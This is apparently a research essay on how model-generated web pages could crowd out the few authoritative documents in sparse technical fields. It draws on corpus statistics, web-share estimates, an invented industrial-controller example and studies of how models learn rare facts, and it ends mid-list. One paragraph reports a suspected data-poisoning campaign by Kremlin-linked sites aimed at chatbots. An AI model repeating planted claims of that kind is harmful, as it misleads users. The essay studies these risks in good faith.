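# Generated text in thinly documented technical fields and the reliability of future language models

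## Thinly documented fields and the argument for concern

Language models learn nearly everything they can state about the world from text that developers collect, mostly from the web. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have also been posting the output of language models on the web, so developers now collect some of that too. This may matter little for a subject like basketball, which human writers have covered heavily. But some technical subjects are documented in only a few dozen manuals, standards and papers. A modest number of machine-written pages could outnumber those documents, and later models would then learn the subject mostly from the output of earlier ones.

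In *Position*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) worry about languages and communities with little text online, because generated content overwhelms a small body of real data more easily than a large one. The same reasoning seems to apply to technical fields, but how far it holds depends on how models learn and on what "overwhelms" means.

### How a language model gets its information

Developers train language models on a corpus, a large collection of text, and many keep theirs private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its own, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built. The web text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages that software gathers by following links. The initial collection had 252.6 billion documents. Removing spam, non-English pages and other unsuitable material left 38.8 billion, and removing copies and near-copies left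 9.7 billion. The final mixture, which also includes academic PDFs, computer code and encyclopedia articles, holds 3.87 billion documents. Common Crawl supplies 76.1% of its text.

Some of the filtering rules directly affect technical writing. Ettinger and colleagues dropped documents from their PDF collection if they were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. Such rules presumably remove a lot of junk, but they would also remove a manual that consists mainly of parameter tables. A document can therefore be on the open web for years and never be used to train the model.

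Software next cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence affects the weights just as a true one does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models can reproduce errors from their training text.

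Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, selected sets of examples. Fine-tuning is part of a stage that many developers call post-training. They use it to teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and often to make it state fewer falsehoods.

The finished model holds its information only implicitly, in the weights, which makes the information expensive to update and hard to trace to a source, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out. Retrieval is a way around both problems. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) describes the standard arrangement. Software converts the user's question into a list of numbers, compares it with similar lists for the documents in a database, and passes the few closest documents to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from both. Chatbots that search the web work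 on the same principle. Generated text can therefore reach a user either through the weights, if the model was trained on it months earlier, or through a page that the search has just fetched.

### Sparse domains and contamination

A sparse domain is a subject with few authoritative documents in the text available for training. Authoritative documents are those that people with direct knowledge of the subject wrote or checked, such as manuals, standards and primary research. There is no agreed number for how few documents make a domain sparse. A field can have many printed manuals and still be sparse if nobody has scanned them.

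The idea of a thinly documented field overlaps with that of the long tail, the many facts and topics that each appear only a few times in a corpus. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) include specialised technical practice in the long tail, along with obscure history and languages with little written material. They also observe that a fact can be rare on the general web but foundational in its field.

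An older, related idea is the "data void", a term that Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, applied to search queries for which little relevant material exists, or only bad material. One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of algorithmically generated entries from services such as AccuWeather and City-Data, which produce a page for every town in the country. Automatically generated pages were therefore crowding out human writing on some subjects well before ChatGPT. A language model can now produce several fluent paragraphs about a subject on which it has almost no information.

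Generated text, or synthetic text, is text written wholly or mostly by a language model. It may be accurate, as when someone gives a model a manual and asks for a summary. Contamination is the unlabelled presence of generated text in a corpus that developers treat as human-written. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes people who must assemble such a corpus from the text alone, with no record of which documents came from a model. It addresses incidental contamination, which occurs when people publish model output where developers later collect it.

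Researchers also use "contamination" for the leaking of test questions into training data, which inflates a model's scores. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) extends that sense to reworded versions of the questions. A collection written entirely by models can be almost free of leaked questions, at least as measured by exact overlap. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports an audit of text that models had produced by rephrasing web pages. The audit flagged any document that shared ten consecutive tokens or words with a test question. In the worst configuration, it flagged 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%.

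In poisoning, someone deliberately plants misleading text so that models will repeat it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, suggested that a network of Kremlin-linked sites was doing this. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots the following month, found that only 5% of 416 answers supported the false claims. The chatbots referred to the network's sites almost only when asked narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The audit used only 13 prompts, but it makes it plausible that a chatbot can use a bad source because good ones are scarce, even if no one has successfully attacked the model's training.

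Developers also make synthetic data on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues follow pretraining with a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, more than half of which come from sources they label synthetic. They know which data are synthetic, and they can test a candidate set first by training on an even mix of that set and ordinary web text and comparing the result with training on web text alone. Nobody runs that test on a generated page that enters through a crawl. Good results from selected synthetic data are therefore weak evidence that contamination is harmless.

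### Two parts of reliability

A model is reliable on a subject to the extent that it gives correct answers and declines to answer when it does not know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measure these separately, with 6,000 questions that models must answer without looking anything up. If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, then

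accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The second figure is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. For example, one question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. If the model replies that it is not certain, that counts as an abstention.

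A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the November 2025 results, one version of GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, or about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%, or about 22 wrong answers per hundred. Newer models have replaced both, but the contrast shows that accuracy alone does not indicate how often a model gives wrong answers.

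How much worse a wrong answer is than no answer depends on how the answer will be used. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question itself, awarding one point for a correct answer and nothing for an abstention, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. An answer with probability q of being right scores q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when q exceeds t. At a threshold of 0.9, probably the lowest that someone adjusting heavy machinery would want, an error loses nine points.

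### The controller example

In an invented case, an industrial controller, a small computer that runs factory machinery, went out of production decades ago but is still used in some plants. The text available for training includes forty authentic documents about it: the manual, some service bulletins, and a few papers and notes by engineers who worked on it. Each year, two more authentic documents and twenty generated pages appear, the latter on spare-parts sites and in automatic troubleshooting guides, for example. The models that generate these pages were not trained on the manual, so they draw on training text about controllers in general.

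Only three of the forty documents mention the setting for how long the controller keeps its outputs on after it loses contact with the supervising computer. Suppose most newer controllers use a different value. A model that has not learned the correct value will tend to give the more common one, and the page it writes will look plausible. In a corpus the size of Ettinger and colleagues' final mixture, the forty documents would make up about one in every 97 million documents.

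The case also shows that one part of reliability can change without the other. Today's model may retain too little of those three documents to answer, and if it is well tuned, it will decline. A later model, trained on fifty pages that agree on the wrong value, may state that value. Accuracy is unchanged because neither model gives the correct answer, but the technician is worse off with a wrong value than with no answer.

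### The argument in five premises

1. Generated text can become the majority of the text on a sparse domain.
2. Models learn rare facts from few documents, and learn them weakly.
3. False accounts can displace true ones, and repeated training on generated text erases rare material.
4. Filtering, and provenance records (records of who or what produced a text, when, and from which sources), will not undo this.
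5. Other safeguards, such as retrieval, will not make up for it.

Conclusion: future language models will be less reliable in sparse domains.

"Less reliable" could mean less reliable than today's models, or less reliable than the same future models would have been without the contamination. The second claim is easier to believe, since better training methods could raise reliability overall while contamination limits the gains in some areas. It is also harder to test, because nobody can observe uncontaminated versions of those models.

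The argument needs all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. They are not really independent, since a filter good enough to undo the damage would also stop generated text from becoming the majority of the training corpus. Still, one working remedy would defeat the argument, however serious the harm would otherwise be.

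Whether generated text forms a majority depends on what is counted. If documents are counted, generated pages must outnumber about forty authentic ones. If tokens are counted, a long manual outweighs many short articles. If statements about the one obscure setting are counted, four generated pages are enough to outnumber the true mentions. The premise that generated text forms a majority would fail if few people generate pages on subjects that hardly anyone looks up, or if removing near-copies leaves only a handful of those pages. Newly scanned manuals would also make a generated majority less likely.

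The claim about weak learning would be hard to defend if models could reliably recall details that appear in two or three documents. It would also be much weaker if developers could compensate for rarity by repeating good documents during training. Ettinger and colleagues already repeat the web pages their quality classifier ranks highest, up to seven times.

Whether generated pages displace genuine documents depends a good deal on whether their errors agree. If twenty generated pages give twenty different values for the setting, three genuine documents that agree may still prevail, but if all twenty repeat the same value from newer controllers, they reinforce one another. Evidence that the errors vary, or that models learn more from text that resembles a manual, would weaken the premise. The claim about erasure, which researchers discuss as model collapse, depends on whether the genuine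 documents stay in the corpus. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Communications of the ACM that in practice generated text is added to human text instead of replacing it, which slows the decline. Anyone defending the premise has to show that rare material fades even when the human text remains.

A filter would address the concern if it caught most generated pages and kept nearly all the genuine ones. The second requirement is probably harder to meet in a sparse domain. Losing even one authentic document in forty would be a problem if it were one of the three about this controller. Provenance records would have to cover old documents, which predate any such scheme. But developers may not need to trace every page on the web. For this controller, a short list of trusted documents would be enough if someone compiled it.

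Retrieval would keep models reliable if the search ranked the manual above the generated pages and the model then followed the manual. The manual has to be in the searchable collection, and Badhe and colleagues caution that retrieval systems may themselves favour well-covered material. Correct answers from search-equipped models on questions where generated pages heavily outnumber authoritative ones would be evidence against the premise. So would a model declining to answer when it finds nothing trustworthy, though the technician would still have to find the manual.

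## How quickly generated text can outnumber authoritative text

Estimates of how much of the web is generated range from about 10% to about 50%, partly because researchers have counted different things. Some estimate the stock, which is everything online at a given moment, and others estimate the flow, which is what is published in a given month or year. The premise that generated text can become the majority in a thinly documented field is about the stock, since developers train on old pages as well as new ones, but the flow determines how fast the stock changes.

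### The stock

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), examined 490,000 English-language web pages, 10,000 drawn at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. The researchers ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (generated), and counted pages that scored 0.2 or more. About 10% of the July 2026 pages met that threshold.

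That count includes pages a person wrote and a model then substantially edited. An engineer who asks a chatbot to rewrite a correct service note would add to the count, even though the information came from someone who knew the machine. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so perhaps one of the ten percentage points is error.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained generated or AI-edited text, based on 5.1 million pages in all languages. Their estimate for English pages is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's, and one month of growth cannot explain the difference. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and ran their detectors only on the main text, whereas Pew used all the text in the body of the page, which presumably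 includes menus and footers. They also corrected for the generated pages that detectors miss. That correction depends on how well the detectors work on today's web, which nobody can check directly, so 32.8% is less certain than its narrow margin (32.2% to 33.4%) suggests. Pew's 10% is still probably too low, because Pew did not correct for missed pages.

The two groups agree more closely on where the generated text is. The table's first two columns of figures give the percentages of pages that Bestvater and colleagues flagged, and the last column gives the corrected estimate from Visokay and colleagues.

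| Domain | Flagged, early 2021 | Flagged, 2026 | Corrected estimate, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The small figures should be read with caution, since Pew's 2026 figure for .gov, for example, comes from about five flagged pages out of 669. But in both 2026 columns, the figures for university and government sites are far below those for commercial ones. This is mildly reassuring for fields that rely mainly on government standards or university research, because the people who run those sites do not seem to be replacing these documents with generated text. The documents' share of all text on a subject can still shrink as generated pages accumulate on .com sites.

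Visokay and colleagues also grouped sites by centrality, a measure of how many other sites link to them that gives more weight to links from well-linked sites. They estimate that 11.6% of pages on the most central sites contain generated or edited text, compared with 27.5% on the least central. The two least central groups, mainly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, hold about 70% of pages and account for about 79% of the increase since December 2021. Most pages about a discontinued controller would probably be on sites like these, run by parts dealers and repair firms. Even there, pages with generated text were still a minority in August 2026.

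### The flow

Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 35% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot that were dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random subset of the web. They probably include a larger share of news and blog posts, which tend to have dates. The 35% is an average over more than three years of publishing, so the share among the newest pages may be higher.

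About a third of recent pages can be generated while the share among all pages online stays near a tenth, if most pages are older. For a rough calculation, suppose undated pages follow the same pattern as dated ones, so that the detector flags 35% of the pages written since ChatGPT and 1% of the older ones. If it flags 10% of all pages, then only about 26% of the pages online are recent.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, came closer to measuring the flow of generated text directly. They took 33 monthly samples of websites, covering August 2022 to May 2025, from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages. For each site, they took the earliest archived copy of one page and ran its longest paragraph through a commercial version of the Pangram detector. The detector classified about 35% of sites newly published by mid-2025 as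 AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT.

The highest estimate is for articles. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from May 2026, covers 55,400 English-language articles and averages the results of three detectors. A year after ChatGPT's release, 35.9% of new articles were mostly generated. The share reached 49.6% in early 2025 and has stayed near 50% since, with 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite suggests that the share stopped rising because publishers found that generated articles do badly in search results. As a search-marketing firm, Graphite has an interest in that explanation. This is less of a reason to doubt the percentages, because each detector shows a similar trend and Graphite describes its method in detail.

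Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) treats the plateau as a sign that the feared takeover has not happened, at least so far. That is a fair reading for new articles, but the generated share of all existing articles can still rise. If half of new articles are generated every year, that share will keep moving toward half as new articles accumulate.

If the generated share of new text holds steady, the generated share of the stock should rise more and more slowly. But Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 a year since then. This may be partly because Graphite's sample consists of articles, so it would miss an increase in generated product pages or company websites. People may also be publishing more in total, or rewriting what they already have online. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) examined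 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, and about 14% of them appeared to have moved from human to generated text. In a separate sample of long-standing sites that turned up in Bing searches, those that are now mostly generated had a median of 2.3 times as many newly archived addresses after ChatGPT's release as before, compared with 0.7 times for the other sites. Extra volume from sites like these could raise the generated share of the stock even if the generated share of new articles stayed at half.

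The plateau could also be partly an illusion if detectors miss text from newer models. He and Govindan saw a dip in generated sites among those first archived in late 2025, and suspected that their detector was missing some because it completely missed text from several 2026 models. Graphite tested its three detectors on articles from three recent models, and they missed less than 5% in every case, but it did not test them on generated drafts that people had edited.

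### The null result on accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had become less accurate or less varied as generated text spread. To measure variety, they compared pairs of pages using lists of numbers that represent meaning, like those used in retrieval. Average similarity was 33% higher among generated or assisted sites (0.0701) than among the rest (0.0526), and months with more generated text had more similar pages overall. These were random pages on unrelated subjects, so the result does not establish that generated pages on a single subject share their errors. Similarity could still be a problem in a sparse domain, because twenty pages that resemble one another may well repeat the same mistake.

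To measure accuracy, the researchers had a language model extract up to five checkable claims from each site, and people recruited online looked for evidence for and against them. The researchers then compared the share of refuted claims in each month with the amount of generated text and found no significant relationship. If anything, months with more generated text had a slightly lower share of refuted claims (a correlation of −0.19, with a p-value of 0.27).

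This is limited evidence against a collapse in accuracy on ordinary subjects. Fifty people checked five sites each, so the study covered at most 250 sites, or fewer than eight per month on average. With 33 monthly points, a correlation would need to be about 0.34 or stronger to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

The result is nearly uninformative for sparse domains. A random sample of a few hundred sites will almost never include a page about one old controller, and even if every page about it were wrong, the average for the web would not visibly change. If such a page did turn up, the method would probably not count its error, because only claims marked "Refuted" counted as errors. A checker with a minute or two per claim would search established sources for the controller's correct setting, find nothing, and choose "Not Enough Evidence". The same scarcity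 of good documents makes a false value hard for readers to catch.

### The crossover time

Without a direct measurement, simple arithmetic can at least show what it would take for generated pages to outnumber authentic documents. Let A be the number of authentic documents that exist now, a the number of new authentic ones each year, and g the number of generated pages each year, starting from none. After t years there are A + at authentic documents and gt generated pages. The two are equal when gt = A + at, so

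t = A / (g − a)

If g is no larger than a, the generated pages never catch up.

Generated pages about the controller equal the authentic documents in number after 40/(20 − 2), or about 2.2 years. For a subject with 100,000 documents, 10,000 new authentic ones a year and 20,000 generated pages a year, this takes 100,000/(20,000 − 10,000), or 10 years, although generated pages make up two thirds of the new material from the beginning.

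Under the formula, being small does not by itself make a subject cross over sooner. The controller is vulnerable because g is large relative to both A and a. If the large subject also received generated pages at ten times its authentic flow, or 100,000 a year, it would cross over in about 1.1 years. The effect of size therefore depends largely on whether smaller subjects receive proportionally fewer generated pages.

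The flow might be lower than twenty pages a year, because people usually generate pages to attract visitors and hardly anyone looks up a discontinued controller. At five pages a year, the crossover would take about 13 years, and at three it would take 40. But a parts dealer who generates a page for every item in a catalogue will produce one for the controller too, whether or not anyone reads it. The automatic entries for Harrold-Oklaunion came about in much the same way. One person could also produce twenty pages in an afternoon, whereas outnumbering the authoritative pages on the large subject would take a sustained effort by many people.

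The flows can also change quickly. Contaldi (2026) found that monthly submissions of mathematics papers to arXiv, an online archive, doubled within a year as AI agents became able to work on their own for long periods. If the large subject's generated flow started at 20,000 pages a year and rose steadily by 5,000 each year, the crossover would come after about 4.6 years instead of 10.

All these figures count documents. Counting words or individual statements gives very different answers for the same controller. Suppose the forty documents contain 200,000 words, much of it in the manual, and that new authentic documents average 1,000 words and generated pages 800. Generated pages then add 16,000 words a year and authentic documents add 2,000, so the generated text catches up after about 14 years. If one in five generated pages mentions the controller's loss-of-contact setting, they add four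 mentions a year. The authentic documents already contain three mentions and gain another perhaps every seven years, so the generated mentions catch up in about nine months. For a technician who needs that one value, the count of mentions seems the most relevant of the three, although it is only a rough guide to what a model will learn.

The training corpus can also differ from the web because of filtering. A filter changes the crossover time only if it removes a larger share of the authentic documents than of the generated pages, or the reverse. Dropping half of each would leave the crossover time unchanged, because the halves cancel in the formula. Removing near-copies may well eliminate a larger share of the generated pages. If only three of the controller's twenty new generated pages survived each year, the crossover would move from 2.2 years to 40. A rule against table-heavy documents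 could instead remove more of the authentic documents and make the crossover come sooner.

The formula also treats every page as permanent. If half of the generated pages about the controller went offline each year, their number would level off at about forty and never pass the slowly growing authentic total. This would limit the damage for a developer who used only the latest snapshot of the web. But Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, so a developer who combined several years of them could still collect pages that had gone offline.

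### Evidence on narrow subjects

Nobody appears to have measured the generated share of text on a subject as narrow as one product or one technique, and the closest measurements cover whole fields. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) estimates the share for ten branches of computer science, from 6.7% of papers in robotics to 20.2% in a category on computing and society. In medical journals, *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found generated text in 2.7% of articles overall but 8.6% of those on global health. *SnapJudge* (2026) examined a narrower kind of text, mathematical proofs, and flagged 17.6% of those in a sample of arXiv papers from August 2026 as generated, but the proofs came from every branch of mathematics and from other fields.

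Studies of news and search use even broader categories. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found more AI use in articles on weather, technology and health than in those on crime or religion. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos checked the pages that four AI search engines cited in answers about politics, health and the environment, and found that about 16% were generated. Rates vary so much between fields that the average for the web is a poor guide to any one of them. But each of these categories covers thousands of documents, and the share of generated text on a small subject within one could be close to zero or close to 100%.

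Some people generate text on narrow subjects in bulk. He and Govindan found 18 mostly generated sites that shared one advertising account. Each site covered a single keyword, such as eggs, and had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts. Together they had more than 290,000. The smallest had about 200 times as many posts as there are authentic documents about the controller. On another site, the car-maintenance guides published after ChatGPT's release all began with the same stray piece of formatting code, almost certainly left over from a model's output.

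Eggs and car maintenance are popular subjects, though, and the owner of the 18 sites presumably wanted advertising revenue. About 80% of the mostly generated sites in He and Govindan's crawl sample had a clear financial incentive, which fits the view that people will mostly leave obscure subjects alone. But the researchers could find no such incentive for roughly one in seven of the generated sites that publish articles, including small blogs about bird care, gemstones and the rules of board games. Some people evidently generate pages on minor subjects with little prospect of being paid.

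The first premise therefore rests on arithmetic and on cases like these. It is easy to accept that generated text can outnumber authoritative text, since a few dozen pages would be enough for the controller, but no one knows how often this has already happened. Someone could find out without much work by choosing a few hundred obscure products at random, pulling every page that mentions them from several years of Common Crawl, and estimating how many are generated. Parts listings and tables would be hard to classify, because detectors need a reasonable amount of prose. But even a rough count would show whether an estimate of twenty generated pages a year is typical for a product like the controller or far too high.

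## How models learn facts that appear rarely

In the controller example, a model would have to learn the loss-of-contact setting from three documents. If three are too few, the model would not have known the value anyway, so contamination would destroy less knowledge than the argument for concern implies. The main danger would then be that a model that now declines to answer starts giving a wrong value. The risk therefore depends on both how many mentions a model needs and how it responds when it has seen too few.

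### Counting the documents behind a fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compares models' accuracy on quiz questions with the number of training documents relevant to each question. The comparison requires models whose training text is public, so the study mainly uses the BLOOM and GPT-Neo families, which range from 125 million to 176 billion parameters.

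The researchers counted the documents relevant to each question using entity linking, in which software recognises the people, places and things in a text and matches each to a database entry. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text this way took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counts if it mentions both Dante and Florence.

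A document that mentions both Dante and Florence may not say that Dante was born there. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Of 40 matching documents, therefore, only about 13 might give the answer.

The relationship was strong despite this noise. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% of those that had around ten thousand. Questions with fewer relevant documents were apparently not harder in themselves, because people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest.

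To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus. They then chose 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining 70% or so of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

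The causal evidence is therefore strongest for common facts. For rare facts, the experiment mainly shows that the model had learned very little from a handful of documents. But each model trained on its corpus only once, and developers can now repeat documents they consider valuable.

### Popularity, model size and retrieval

For *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) wrote 14,000 questions from entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used Wikipedia page views, rather than document counts, as a proxy for how often each subject is discussed on the web. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a much larger GPT-3 model scored 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since a model can often infer a person's country from their name.

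Mallen and colleagues concluded that the extra facts larger models learn are mostly about popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues were a little more positive about size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, but so slowly that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people or a strong specialised system. That estimate comes from BLOOM models that span a factor of about 300 in size, and it extrapolates to one more than five million times larger than the largest of them. The result is good evidence that increasing size alone was an inefficient way to improve accuracy on rare facts in 2022, but it is a poor forecast of what later models can do, because developers have also changed the data and the training.

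Collecting more web text may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora that different groups had assembled in different ways, and found that the same facts tended to be rare in all of them (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). For the controller, another web crawl would probably find the same few documents, whereas scanning old manuals could add new ones.

Retrieval helped more. GPT-Neo models became much more accurate, especially on rare facts, when Kandpal and colleagues gave them a paragraph containing the answer. Mallen and colleagues found that a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a search tool beat the larger GPT-3 without one on questions about the least popular subjects. But retrieval also changed GPT-3's answer from correct to wrong on 10% of all their questions, usually because the search returned a paragraph that didn't contain the answer.

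Search can be weaker on obscure subjects. In *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kumar, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the top 20 results included a passage with the answer for about 55% of the rarest questions, compared with 73% to 79% on standard question sets. Giving GPT-3 the top passage lowered its accuracy on those rare questions from 22.1% to 18.2%. Today's search tools and models are better, but they still depend on a relevant document existing.

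### How much a model can store

When a model trained on real text gets a fact wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model lacked the capacity to store the fact or saw it too few times. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated these causes by training models on biographies of invented people. Software gave each person six random attributes, such as a birth date and an employer, and turned them into short biographies with varied wording. Because the attributes were random, a model could get them right only by storing them, and the researchers could calculate how much information it had stored.

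Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge language models store in bits. Recording which of eight equally likely values a setting has takes three bits. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, models stored about two bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about one. At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. A controller's setting would need only a few bits, so if a model fails to learn it, the cause is more likely to be too few exposures than too little capacity.

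An exposure is one appearance during training, so a developer can add exposures by repeating documents. Ettinger and colleagues repeated their best web pages up to seven times. Seven repetitions would turn three mentions of the setting into 21, which is still well short of 100, though the experiments do not establish a minimum for learning a particular fact.

Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven eighths of the training text with junk, which consisted of biographies drawn from 100 million other invented people, most of whom the model never encountered. The useful biographies still appeared 100 times each, but the model stored about 20 times less information about them. With 300 exposures, it stored three times less than it had with 100 exposures and no junk, and with 1,000 it stored 1.3 times less. When the junk instead described the same 1,000 people repeatedly, there was no loss. Labelling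 the useful text cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold.

This is a reason to worry about generated text on every subject, not only controllers, because it may dilute the whole corpus. But the experiment probably overstates the danger. Seven eighths is far above any current estimate of the generated share of the web. Generated pages also tend to resemble one another, as Dolezal and colleagues found, which makes them more like the repetitive junk that did no damage. Pages full of invented dates, part numbers and settings would be closer to the harmful kind of junk.

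Allen-Zhu and Li give the serial number of a random product as an example of web information that a model may have no use for. In a sparsely documented field, a setting on a discontinued controller has much the same statistical profile, because it is arbitrary, appears rarely, and does not help to predict anything else. A technician may one day need that setting, but training has no way of giving it extra weight for that reason.

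### Thresholds in the training mixture

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues found that a model can learn almost nothing from a small source even after training on it many times. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and varied the share of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many biographies to learn, stayed near zero up to 30% and reached 80% accuracy when the share was 40%.

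Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the training text, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy remained near zero. Whether a model learns a fact therefore depends on the fact's share of the training text as well as the number of exposures.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training tends to use it wherever it reduces the prediction penalty most. A common pattern of English reduces the penalty on a huge number of tokens, whereas one person's birth date reduces it only on the few tokens where that date comes up. A larger model has already captured more of the common patterns, so its next unit of capacity is worth more on rare facts. For a model of capacity M, this gives

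threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

where α describes how quickly the penalty on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.283 from their web data and measured 1.152 in a separate experiment with biographies of varying frequency. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare.

They also tested the idea on newer models, using the questions from Mallen and colleagues. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models generally reached 60% accuracy on less popular subjects, though the effect of size varied between families. This tempers the earlier pessimism about size, since larger models do learn rarer facts, but a fact can still be too rare for any of them to learn.

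The formula also gives a rough idea of the effect of general dilution. Suppose generated text on other subjects made a corpus a third larger without adding anything about the controller. The frequency of the true setting would fall by a quarter, and a model about 28% larger would make up for it, which is a small increase compared with the 300-fold range of model sizes in the BLOOM family. Dilution from unrelated pages is therefore a fairly minor problem if the formula holds at today's scales, which is uncertain because Gu and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on models of at most 6.9 billion parameters. Contradictory pages about the controller itself seem more dangerous.

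Gu and colleagues caution that thresholds will look less sharp in real text because some facts are easier to learn than others. This may be why Kandpal and colleagues saw accuracy rise gradually rather than suddenly. An average over thousands of questions with different thresholds would look smooth.

Because of the threshold, discarding some facts from the training data can help a model learn more facts overall. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues discarded about 44% of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, and accuracy across the whole original set rose from near zero to about 40%. When they discarded only 37.5%, accuracy was near zero. This method is useful to a developer who wants a model to know as many facts as possible, but it doesn't help a technician who needs facts about a controller that were discarded.

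Their other remedy suits sparse domains better. They condensed real Wikipedia biographies into short lines of name, birth date and occupation, and added these to the full text. When the added lines were 30% as long as the original text, the model learned about 20 times as many facts. Someone could do the same with the controller's parameter table, but they would first have to find the manual and decide that the work was worthwhile.

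Other parts of the process may add to the problem. Badhe and colleagues explain that a rare fact adjusts the weights infrequently, and that later training on common material can overwrite those adjustments. They add that a model can often lower its penalty by predicting a generic continuation instead of the specific one. In the controller example, the generic continuation is the value that newer controllers use.

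### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses a statistical argument about rare facts to set a lower limit on the error rate of any model that has only been pretrained, whatever its size or design. Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to cover questions and "I don't know" answers.

The idea goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If someone catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet caught. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern birthdays that never appeared. A model that always answers will get nearly all of those wrong.

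The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so nothing else in the corpus helps to predict them.
- The training examples are all true, and there is one fixed way of stating each fact.
- The questions come from the same distribution as the training examples.
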